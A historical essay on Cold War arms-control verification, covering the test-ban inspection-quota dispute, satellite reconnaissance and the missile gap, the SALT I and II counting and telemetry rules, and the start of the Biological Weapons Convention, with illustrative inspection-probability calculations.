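Eisenhower proposed a meeting of scientists in April 1958, shortly after the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The Soviet scientists suggested 100 to 110 control posts, supplemented by ordinary earthquake stations. Western scientists objected that an operator could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. Two American physicists calculated that reliable identification down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations.

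William Penney, the head of the British delegation, offered a compromise based on five kilotons. The conference accepted his proposal for 170 to 180 posts, with 160 to 170 on land and about 10 on ships, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The network was supposed to identify at least 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. That left between 20 and 100 events a year on the continents that might be explosions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one.

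This was a large concession for a closed society. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference for the CIA, estimates that the plan would put 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. The Soviet scientists also accepted the principle of inspecting suspicious sites, and occasional flights over their territory to collect air samples, in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers. They left open who would order an inspection. Western governments wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while Moscow wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

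Some American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville thought the conference showed the opposite, because Soviet scientists pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, and a country planning to cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one. The Soviet scientists mainly resisted the parts of the plan that involved foreign observers, overflights or free movement.

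### New data and a large hole

The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. The United States set off several more in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series, just before diplomats from the three nuclear powers opened formal negotiations in Geneva on 31 October. On 5 January 1959 the American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the new records undermined the experts' conclusions. Earthquakes that resembled an explosion of a given size seemed to be 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had thought. Their network would reach 90 per cent identification only at about 20 kilotons.

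Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. But only two of the eight underground shots in the series had produced records good enough to judge the network by, and the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* acknowledged the limits of so small a sample. The panel recommended improving the instruments and placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones.

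Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then showed that a tester could muffle an explosion by firing it in a very large underground cavity. In theory this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, though the panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The Americans presented the idea at Geneva in late 1959. The physicist Hans Bethe thought the Soviet scientists seemed stunned, since it implied that the Soviets might cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. They also refused to draw conclusions from Hardtack II because its seismographs differed from those the experts had specified.

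The American estimates were far too pessimistic. Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, while Richards and Zavales put the number at about 7,500. In the 1960s seismologists also found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. By the early 1970s they knew that almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion.

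Soviet secrecy helped those who were pessimistic about detecting tests. In 1960 Soviet scientists reported that an underground explosion of 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia had shaken the ground as strongly as a five-kiloton explosion would have in Nevada. The claim is consistent with what seismologists know today, and it suggested that tests in parts of the Soviet Union would be easier to detect than tests in Nevada. Latter refused to believe it because the Soviets had supplied no confirming details. If they had published the records, they would have had better evidence for their argument that a few inspections were enough.

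### From twenty inspections to seven

In 1959, Soviet negotiators said the number of inspections should be a political decision, while Western negotiators wanted technical criteria to trigger each one. An annual quota was a compromise. The host country would know the maximum number of visits in advance, and the other side could choose which events to inspect.

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts then equated with about 20 kilotons. The proposal included a quota of inspections covering roughly 30 per cent of unidentified events, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union. On 19 March the Soviet delegation accepted the magnitude limit, on condition that smaller tests stop too, but did not propose a number of inspections. By March 1961 the Soviet Union was offering three a year, while the United States still wanted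 20. The Americans later asked for 12 to 20.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and on 28 November it presented a draft treaty that dropped inspections altogether. The Geneva conference ended in January 1962. Two months later the talks moved to a committee of 18 nations (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests*, 1970).

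American research was meanwhile lowering the estimated number of suspicious events. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, American scientists had expected 60 to 100 unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75, but now expected 10 to 15. A quota of 12 to 20 inspections would have covered nearly all of them. In March 1962, however, the United States dropped the magnitude limit and sought to ban smaller explosions as well. That raised the estimate to between 50 and 75 events a year, most of them around the Kamchatka Peninsula in the far east. The United States and Britain left the quota blank in the new draft treaty they presented on 27 August 1962, but the British delegate Joseph Godber spoke of "a double handful at most".

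After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, both governments wanted an agreement, and a misunderstanding made one look closer than it was. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, on 30 October and 7 November. Dean said afterwards that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but Khrushchev believed Dean had said two to four. In late October, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, also told the Soviet scientist Yevgeni Fedorov that Washington could lower its figure if Moscow again accepted a small number. Khrushchev later said that he had used reports of these conversations to persuade his Council of Ministers to offer three. American delegates denied the Soviet account of Dean's talks, but they never denied the Soviet account of Wiesner's.

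Khrushchev offered two to three inspections a year in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962. Inspectors would travel in Soviet aircraft with screened windows and carry no cameras. Kennedy (1963), in a reply dated 28 December, welcomed Khrushchev's acceptance of the principle of inspection. Kennedy considered inspection essential to a reliable agreement, not just a concession to Congress. He continued to ask for 8 to 10 inspections a year and promised not to use them to gather other intelligence.

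In private talks in January 1963, the Americans wanted to settle how an inspection would work before fixing the number. They offered to let the host exclude sensitive defence installations, provided there was a remedy if the host abused that right. The Soviet side wanted agreement on two or three inspections first and would not discuss the details. The two sides had argued before about which question to settle first, and the talks ended on 31 January without agreement.

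During the week of 18 February, William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, lowered the American figure to seven inspections a year. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six, and Wiesner thought five would be enough. On 24 April the American and British ambassadors gave Khrushchev a joint letter from Kennedy and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the letter said the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from the same week on Papers Past, said the ambassadors had also proposed a seven-year total, believed to be 30, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev did not accept, and on 14 June he publicly ruled out any inspections.

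### What three or seven visits could find

Suppose, for illustration, that instruments record 60 ambiguous events in the Soviet Union in a year, a number within the American estimate for 1962, and that one of them is an illegal test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits give them a 5 per cent chance of reaching the right one. Seven visits give them a 12 per cent chance, and even 20 give them only 33 per cent.

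Under the Western drafts, the United States would choose which Soviet events to inspect, and could use spies and satellites as well as seismic records to decide. If it could dismiss 48 of the 60 events as probable earthquakes, and the test was among the other 12, three visits would have a 25 per cent chance of including the test and seven would have a 58 per cent chance. If the events were instead chosen at random from all 60, three visits would have a 5 per cent chance and seven would have 12 per cent, so narrowing the list would help more than adding four visits.

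A government developing a weapon will probably need several tests, and each one adds to the risk of being caught. The table gives the chance that inspectors visit at least one illegal test.

| Illustrative case | 3 visits | 7 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test, chosen by lot from 60 events | 5% | 12% |
| 1 test, chosen from the 12 most suspicious | 25% | 58% |
| 5 tests, chosen by lot from 60 events | 23% | 47% |
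| 5 tests, all among the 12 most suspicious | 84% | over 99% |

These results favour the Soviet claim that a few inspections would deter cheating, provided seismologists could rank events well. In 1963 they had little reason to think they could. The calculated depth of a three-kiloton American test in New Mexico in December 1961 was about 130 kilometres, so the test would have been classed as an earthquake. The calculated position was also so far off that the test site lay outside the 200 square kilometres that Soviet rules would have let inspectors search.

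Even at the right site, inspectors might find no proof of a test. American scientists told Congress in March 1963 that a careful tester could probably leave none, and that they could not quantify the chance of finding any. If inspectors at the right site find proof half the time, the chance of proving a single test among the 12 most suspicious events falls to about 13 per cent with three inspections and 29 per cent with seven.

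Foster gave another reason for wanting more than three inspections. A government has to save one or two for the end of the year, because the other side can test safely once they have all been used. If the government keeps two in reserve, a quota of three leaves it one inspection for most of the year, and a quota of seven leaves it five. In the example with 12 suspicious events, the chance of visiting a single test during that time is 8 per cent with a quota of three and 42 per cent with a quota of seven.

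### Espionage and the Senate

Khrushchev had called Eisenhower's aerial inspection plan espionage in 1955, and he said much the same about test-ban inspections. In July 1963 he said that the Soviet Union would not open its doors to "NATO intelligence agents". Under equal quotas, the Americans would again have learned more than the Soviets.

This fear explains Soviet resistance to inspection in general, but it does not explain well why the Soviet Union refused to go from three inspections a year to seven. Under the terms the United States offered in early 1963, one inspection could cover at most 500 square kilometres. Seven would have covered at most 3,500, less than 0.02 per cent of Soviet territory, and only where instruments had recorded an event. The Soviet Union would have flown the inspectors there by a route it chose. Soviet officials may have worried more that accepting seven inspections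 a year would make it harder to refuse an eighth.

Khrushchev also gave a political reason, telling the American writer Norman Cousins that he had promised his colleagues three inspections would be enough, and that opponents at home and in China would say any further concession only invited new demands. The number of inspections the United States asked for had in fact been falling for three years. But the United States had also dropped the magnitude limit, asked for a larger search area and insisted on settling the procedures first, so he had some grounds for doubting that agreeing on a number would secure a treaty.

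He had better grounds in the Senate, where a treaty needed 67 votes. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark's staff estimated that at most 57 senators would support the current American proposal of seven inspections. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman who led his party's committee on testing, wanted Kennedy to return to the terms of 1958, which he took to mean 20 inspections and 19 internationally staffed posts, and to refuse further bargaining. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded that seven inspections would not deter cheating. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty at all, however many inspections it included.

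The 1963 talks support Krass's view, in the SIPRI study, that the two sides honestly disagreed, even though both were posturing. Five inspections might have satisfied Wiesner and perhaps Khrushchev, but Kennedy would have had to defend that number to senators who were already rejecting seven as too few.

### A ban on what outsiders could see

A treaty that left out underground tests had been available for years. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban on tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused because the United States could go on testing underground and in space. Western governments offered a partial ban again on 27 August 1962, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it allowed underground tests.

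On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, and for the first time did not ask for a pause in underground testing. When negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July, the Western delegates tried once more for a comprehensive treaty. They had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but their hosts told them every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy. The negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

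The treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also bans any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the testing state. It provides for no inspectors, control posts or international organisation, because each government expected to detect violations with its own instruments. Governments were most confident of detecting tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. In 1962 an American panel under Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defence, warned that tests in outer space or inland waters would be hard to detect.

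The treaty needed no inspectors because the tests it banned were easy to detect, but it also required both militaries to give up less than a full ban would have. Jacobson and Stein point out that by the end of 1962 their atmospheric tests were producing less and less new knowledge. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States continue extensive underground testing, and the Senate approved it in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

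## Satellites, SALT and limits on what could be counted, 1956–1979

The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors, and a similar bargain over missiles became possible once American satellites could photograph the launchers. American officials had sought such photographs since before Eisenhower's Open Skies offer of 1955. On 23 November 1954 the Intelligence Advisory Committee (1954), made up of the heads of the American intelligence services, reported "serious gaps" in its knowledge of the Soviet ability to launch a nuclear attack. It considered aerial photography the most practicable additional way to fill those gaps. The next day Eisenhower approved building the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters.

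### Photographs without permission

Balloons were ready before satellites. The US Air Force had begun studying them as camera carriers in the 1940s and had launched more than 500 in tests by the middle of 1954, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. It planned to release them in Europe and let the wind carry them east across the Soviet Union. On 28 June 1955, the State Department received a request to help with the operation, later codenamed Genetrix. Three weeks later, Eisenhower proposed at Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to photograph each other's territory from the air.

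Air Force crews released about 500 camera balloons in January and February 1956 and recovered fewer than 50 of the cameras. The crews could not steer the balloons towards airfields, and many came down in the Soviet Union, where the government put the wreckage on display.

A U-2 pilot could choose his route, but Soviet radar tracked the plane on its first flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956. Eisenhower allowed only about two dozen such flights in almost four years, because each one risked a crisis. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

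The replacement, the Corona satellite, was already close. It photographed the ground from orbit and dropped the film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught by its parachute over the Pacific. The first film came back in August 1960, after more than a year of failures. It covered about 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together and about a fifth of the area that Whitmore had proposed to survey by aircraft. The early pictures were detailed enough to show a large launch site but not a lorry.

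Satellites gave the United States much of the aerial coverage it had asked for under Open Skies. They did not provide the "blueprints" of the Soviet armed forces, the list of installations to check the pictures against, or the observers on the ground. At first, they also gave little protection against surprise attack, because the film took days to reach an interpreter. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites from 1962, but it had less to learn from them, because its attachés could order aerial photographs of the United States by post.

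### The missile gap

Soviet engineers tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik that October. Khrushchev encouraged foreigners to believe he had many more of these missiles. In November 1959 he claimed one factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

American intelligence agencies could not tell whether this was true. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 ICBMs ready by the middle of 1961, while the director of the CIA expected about 150 and the Air Force about 200. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign that year.

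U-2 flights had found no ICBMs deployed away from the test ranges, but they had covered too little of the country to rule them out. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten missile bases scattered at random, and aircraft had photographed 15 per cent of the places where a base might be. The chance of missing all ten would still be about 20 per cent (0.85¹⁰). With half the places photographed, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent (0.5¹⁰). Wide coverage therefore mattered more than fine detail, and Corona satellites provided that coverage. Analysts could also concentrate on railway lines, because the first Soviet ICBM was so large that it had to travel by rail.

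In September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at between 10 and 25. Later research suggests that even this was too high and that about four were operational. The missile gap favoured the United States, which by then had dozens of ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines.

Soviet secrecy had therefore hidden weakness as well as targets for about four years. *A Proposed "Open Skies" Policy* (1976), a classified paper that the physicist Edward Teller wrote for an American intelligence advisory board, describes the Soviet Union of 1955 as "grossly inferior" to the United States and its leaders as unwilling to publicise the fact. While that weakness stayed hidden, Khrushchev could threaten the West over Berlin with missiles he had not built.

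But the United States built missiles in response to an overestimate of the Soviet force. Kennedy sped up the main missile programmes in early 1961, before the estimate fell. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara conceded that year that better information about Soviet plans would have made so large a force unnecessary. President Lyndon Johnson said that satellites had shown American guesses to be far off, and that the country had been building things it did not need. Secrecy was one cause of the build-up, but Kennedy had also promised voters a stronger defence, and the Air Force wanted even more missiles than it got. Still, McNamara's account is more credible because he had run the programme and had no obvious interest in calling it excessive.

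The Soviet Union then lost the benefit of the ruse as well. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba the following year, and many historians think he did so partly to make up the shortfall quickly.

### How Moscow came to tolerate satellites

Soviet officials had called Open Skies espionage, and a Soviet writer on international law in 1960 called the use of satellites for intelligence unlawful. But in July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could replace on-site inspection in verifying a test ban. Both examples come from *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a conference paper by a RAND Corporation analyst.

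Teller gives several reasons why a government might tolerate a satellite but not an aircraft. In 1955 the aircraft proposed for reconnaissance was also the main means of delivering an atomic bomb. People on the ground could see and hear it, its pilot could change course without warning, and it could drop bombs or leaflets. A satellite follows a predictable path and is, in Teller's words, "notoriously poor" at dropping objects. The Soviet Union also had practical reasons to tolerate satellites. It could shoot down a U-2 in 1960 but had no proven means of stopping a satellite, and it soon had satellites of its own to protect.

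The American government kept its satellites secret too. According to Teller, in 1966 a committee appointed by Johnson considered giving satellite photographs to the United Nations and advised against it. One objection was that publication would weaken international support for the American demand for on-site inspection. Some American officials had already concluded that the United States could do without the inspectors it was telling other governments it needed.

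Perry dates that conclusion to 1965 for limits on missile launchers. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, then an assistant secretary of defence, publicly suggested relying on America's "own unilateral capability". After July 1968 the United States was privately prepared to accept an agreement without close inspection, but it officially pressed for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet Union flatly rejected them. Satellites had made the long argument over inspectors less important, at least for weapons visible from space.

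### From the 1964 freeze to SALT I

On 21 January 1964 Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. Strategic weapons are, roughly, those that can reach the other superpower's homeland. Inspectors would verify the freeze by watching declared factories continuously, visiting a limited number of undeclared sites each year, and observing missile tests and space launches.

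The Soviet Union rejected the proposal as inspection without disarmament, but it had other good reasons to refuse. The United States had several times as many ICBMs, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. Inspectors would also have entered the factories where the Soviet Union was trying to catch up.

Formal Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, as the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semyonov recalled in an interview for the American broadcaster WGBH. During the talks, the Soviet ICBM force grew from around 1,000 missiles to around 1,500, according to Russian Life (2007). Nazarkin (2021) writes that in May 1971 the two governments agreed to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defences and on some restrictions on offensive weapons.

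On 26 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two agreements known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, including the large radars that guide them. The Soviet Union later violated the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, froze the number of ICBM launchers and limited the number of missile launchers on submarines.

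SALT I resembled the freeze proposed in 1964 but required much less of the Soviet Union. It let each side modernise its missiles, left out bombers and included no factory visits. It also froze a Soviet lead in missile launchers, whereas the 1964 plan would have frozen a large American lead. Moscow's acceptance therefore does not show that inspection was the only obstacle in 1964. But even after the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers, the 1964 plan would still have required it to let foreigners into its missile factories, and it was still refusing on-site inspection in 1970.

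Coe and Vaynman use the term "closed deal" for an agreement of this kind, which each party checks only through its own observation. This agreement gave the Americans hardly any new targets, because their satellites had already located the Soviet silos, the reinforced shafts from which most ICBMs are launched, and would have kept photographing them without a treaty.

### Three clauses about watching

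The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement contain nearly identical articles on verification. Under the first clause, each party uses its own national technical means to check compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Perry traces the phrase "national technical means" to the test-ban negotiations, where diplomats in 1961 spoke of "existing means of detection", and credits the Soviet side with the word "technical".

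Neither agreement names satellites or defines the term. Soviet negotiators told the Americans informally that U-2 flights were espionage and so fell outside the term, but never made clear whether they objected to flying through Soviet airspace or to the detail in the pictures. The American delegation did not press them. A definition might have excluded some instrument the United States was using, or forced it to reveal what the instrument could do. In Perry's view, this vagueness meant that Moscow might one day reclassify a satellite as a spying device and claim the right to interfere with it.

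The second clause forbids each party to interfere with the other's national technical means when they operate lawfully. This promise was valuable to the United States, which by the mid-1970s relied on a few expensive satellites. Teller warned that the Soviet Union had tested satellite interceptors against its own spacecraft, and that the Americans had no replacements ready to launch. He wanted the government to publish its satellite photographs so that other countries would have reason to object if the Soviets destroyed the satellites.

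The third clause forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" but exempts existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue, but a missile unit could not put new covers over its silos to hide them from satellites. Some Americans later accused the Soviets of exploiting the exemption. To judge such a case, an observer has to know what is under the cover and whether workers were already using one in 1972. A photograph taken in 1975 may not show either.

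The agreements also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could privately ask each other about suspicious activity. But Perry notes that the United States had to disclose some of what it knew to stop a violation, and Soviet officials could learn from the disclosure how to hide the next one.

### Counting silos and leaving out warheads

A silo takes many months to dig, cannot be moved afterwards and is hard to disguise, so analysts in 1972 could count silos from satellite images with high confidence. They could also count missile submarines, which are built at a few known shipyards and return to port between patrols. The Interim Agreement limited both kinds of launcher.

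The SALT I Interim Agreement did not limit missiles themselves or their production, because satellites could not see spare missiles in ordinary warehouses or production under factory roofs. Most importantly, it did not limit warheads. American engineers had developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. Perry considered the ability of national technical means to distinguish a missile with MIRVs from a similar one with a single warhead "nonexistent".

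The United States eventually put the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into 550 silos. This raised the number of warheads those silos could launch from 550 to 1,650 without adding any launchers. Warnke, who later led the American SALT II delegation, told the journalist Walter Pincus in a 1979 interview that the United States had been adding about three warheads a day since SALT I, and that each country tended to expand where it thought it had an edge.

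Inspectors could in principle have counted warheads by looking under the nose cones. Perry doubted that the United States would have agreed to this, because Soviet inspectors going from silo to silo would have seen the fittings of the most advanced American missiles up close. A MIRV inspection would have shown them some of the few American secrets that were not available in print.

But difficulty of inspection does not fully explain the omission. In 1970 the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with on-site inspection. This would have stopped Soviet engineers before they had tested one. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have permitted tests, allowing its engineers to catch up. No satellite could have checked the ban on production. Each government chose terms that protected its position, and the Pentagon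 wanted to keep its lead.

For some weapons, a complete ban was also easier to verify than a numerical limit. Perry thought that outsiders might credibly verify a ban on mobile ICBMs, but probably not a ceiling. One confirmed sighting proves a violation of a ban, whereas checking a ceiling of 100 requires an analyst to know whether a missile seen on Monday is the same one seen on Thursday, and how many others went unseen.

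The 1972 limit on silo size led to confusion between dimensions and volume. The parties agreed not to enlarge silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent in their dimensions. A silo that is 15 per cent wider has 32 per cent more volume at the same depth (1.15²). If it is also 15 per cent deeper, it has 52 per cent more (1.15³), which leaves room for a much larger missile. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) transcribes a 1994 reunion of former officials from both countries, at which an American participant gave this confusion as one reason his side took so long over the wording of the next treaty.

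The United States had also stated its view of how large a replacement missile could be and assumed that the Soviet Union would respect it, but the Soviet Union deployed larger missiles. When Senator Henry Jackson called this a clear violation, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger replied that it violated only the American interpretation of an American statement, and that he was not sure the statement bound the Soviets.

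### The counting rules of SALT II

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings for a second treaty. Each side could have 2,400 strategic launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The MIRV limit was hard to verify because national technical means could not reveal what was inside a given missile.

The negotiators solved it with counting rules. Once a party had flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Every launcher of a type built to fire such a missile counted too, whatever was inside it. The Soviet Union had 180 silos near the Ukrainian towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some for MIRVed missiles and others, which looked similar, for an older missile with one warhead. All of them counted as MIRVed launchers.

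The rules counted ambiguous weapons against their owner's limits. The Soviet Union used part of its MIRV quota on missiles that carried one warhead, but it did not have to open a silo to prove what it had. The treaty treated bombers the same way. To keep a bomber from being counted as a carrier of long-range cruise missiles, its owner had to give it a visible difference related to its function, so that a satellite could tell it apart.

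Missile tests also provided a way to limit the number of warheads, because radars and ships outside the Soviet Union could count the re-entry vehicles in a test. The treaty therefore forbade either side to put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type, which meant ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. Warnke told Pincus that the SS-18 could have carried 30 to 40. The Soviet Union had about 300 SS-18s, so the limit held it to some 3,000 warheads on those missiles instead of at least 9,000. Warnke considered the limit a major Soviet concession, because greater lifting power was the one clear advantage of the Soviet missile force.

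The range of some weapons could not be verified. According to Perry, adding 15 to 20 centimetres of fuselage for fuel could double the range of a 650-mile cruise missile, and no feasible inspection could establish its range. Aerial refuelling made the range of a bomber equally uncertain. The Americans worried that the Soviet Backfire, a medium-range bomber, might reach the United States. The treaty left the Backfire out, and Brezhnev confirmed separately that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Perry had already judged that assurances about how the aircraft would be used were almost worthless for verification.

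President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the agreement in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The Federation of American Scientists' history of the negotiations describes it as a treaty lasting through 1985, a protocol and a statement of principles for later talks. The treaty's main ceiling would start at 2,400 and fall to 2,250. The protocol, which would last about three years, covered several of the hardest questions, including mobile ICBMs and some cruise missiles. The negotiators left lasting answers for SALT III.

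### Missile tests in code

A missile under test radios measurements of its acceleration, fuel consumption and other behaviour to engineers on the ground. Foreign analysts who intercept these signals, called telemetry, can estimate how heavy a load the missile can lift, which photographs cannot show directly. By the 1970s Soviet engineers were encrypting part of their telemetry, and American negotiators objected.

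The dispute mattered more in practice under SALT II, which let each side introduce only one new type of ICBM. The treaty counted a missile as new if certain characteristics, including throw-weight (the load a missile can send towards its target), differed from its predecessor's by more than 5 per cent. Without readable telemetry, an outside analyst might not be able to tell a permitted improvement from a forbidden new missile.

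The treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but it was hard to decide when it did. If the United States complained about a coded signal, the Soviet Union could claim that the coded measurements had nothing to do with the treaty. To answer, the United States would have had to explain which measurements it needed, and so reveal which ones it could intercept. Warnke believed that the negotiators had removed the ambiguity in 1978, but he was too optimistic. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of encrypting data that the treaty required it to leave readable.

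The United States also lost some of its ability to monitor Soviet missile tests when it had to give up its posts near the Soviet border after the revolution in Iran in early 1979. Warnke told Pincus that verification had never depended on any foreign base. In 1994 Cyrus Vance, who had been secretary of state at the time, called the loss "a very important thing". The two statements are compatible if other instruments could replace most of what the posts had collected, but Warnke was defending a treaty before a Senate vote and had a reason to minimise the damage.

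At the same reunion, the former Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin said the Americans had once asked Moscow to allow reconnaissance flights along the Soviet–Turkish border. Moscow refused, and he did not understand why they had asked. He also said that American negotiators cited the difficulty of ratification so often that by the autumn of 1978 Soviet leaders suspected a bargaining trick. Brezhnev, who had no Senate to persuade, personally cared little about verification.

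The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to postpone consideration after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments nevertheless said they would observe the main limits. In May 1986 President Ronald Reagan declared that the Soviet Union had not kept this commitment and that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

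### Whose numbers

In SALT I, the Americans supplied the figures for both sides. The Interim Agreement forbids new construction of ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but does not state how many the Soviet Union had. The usual figure of 1,618 is an American estimate.

Dobrynin claimed that the Soviet side had never been the first to mention a figure for its nuclear arms during the talks. He said it waited for an American number, then accepted it or changed it slightly. This claim is too sweeping, and he admitted to exaggerating elsewhere in the same speech. Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general who worked on the negotiations, recalled at the reunion that his side had prepared its own proposal to lower the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250.

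Dobrynin's account of why this happened is more convincing, because it embarrassed his own ministry. Soviet diplomats knew neither the figures nor the Soviet names of their country's weapons, so they used the Western names. Dobrynin wrote "Backfire" in his telegrams to Moscow and saw the aircraft only in a photograph in an American magazine. When he asked whether diplomats could visit a factory or an airfield to see the weapons under negotiation, he learned that it was impossible. The Soviet Union kept military information from much of its own government, so giving figures to the Americans also meant letting Soviet civilians see them.

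The arrangement also suited Soviet generals because they could judge from each American figure how good American intelligence was, without having to confirm the figure. But it left the Americans with a baseline that was open to dispute. If the United States had miscounted at the start, it might later mistake an old launcher for a violation.

American negotiators therefore insisted on a data exchange, in which each government formally declares what it has. Warnke listed it among the demands the Soviets had conceded between 1972 and 1978. The resulting memorandum, which accompanied the treaty, includes the following figures for 18 June 1979.

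| Declared forces | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of these, for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of these, for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

To reach the ceiling of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers, and the United States 33.

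According to a well-known story, when Semyonov agreed to supply the figures, he told Warnke that the Americans had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. Later writers usually trace the story to *Endgame* (1979), a book on the negotiations by the TIME correspondent Strobe Talbott, who relied heavily on American officials. Warnke did not repeat it when he discussed the data exchange with Pincus that year. The remark is therefore second-hand, although it fits what Dobrynin said about Soviet secrecy.

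If Semyonov did say it, he overstated what his government had given up. The declaration contained totals that the United States already had from satellite counts, and it gave no locations, production figures or numbers of missiles in storage.

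## Hidden Soviet violations and the unverified biological weapons ban, 1972–1992

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreement. The convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins as weapons. Satellites could count the launchers that SALT limited, but they could not detect biological weapons, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was already violating it when it took effect in March 1975.

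### Why the convention had no inspectors

Negotiators had dealt with biological and chemical weapons together for years until Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. According to Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021), the original proposal would have required states to identify facilities that could serve a weapons programme and let an international agency inspect them. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then offered to support it if the verification provisions were removed. The American and British governments agreed because they considered Soviet membership essential. The final text also dropped Britain's proposed ban on research, according to Leitenberg's written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

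The United States gave up little by agreeing to the ban. On 25 November 1969, Nixon had announced that the country would end its offensive biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks without waiting for a treaty. Washington had already decided that it could do without these weapons whatever other states did, so it could accept less verification than for missiles.

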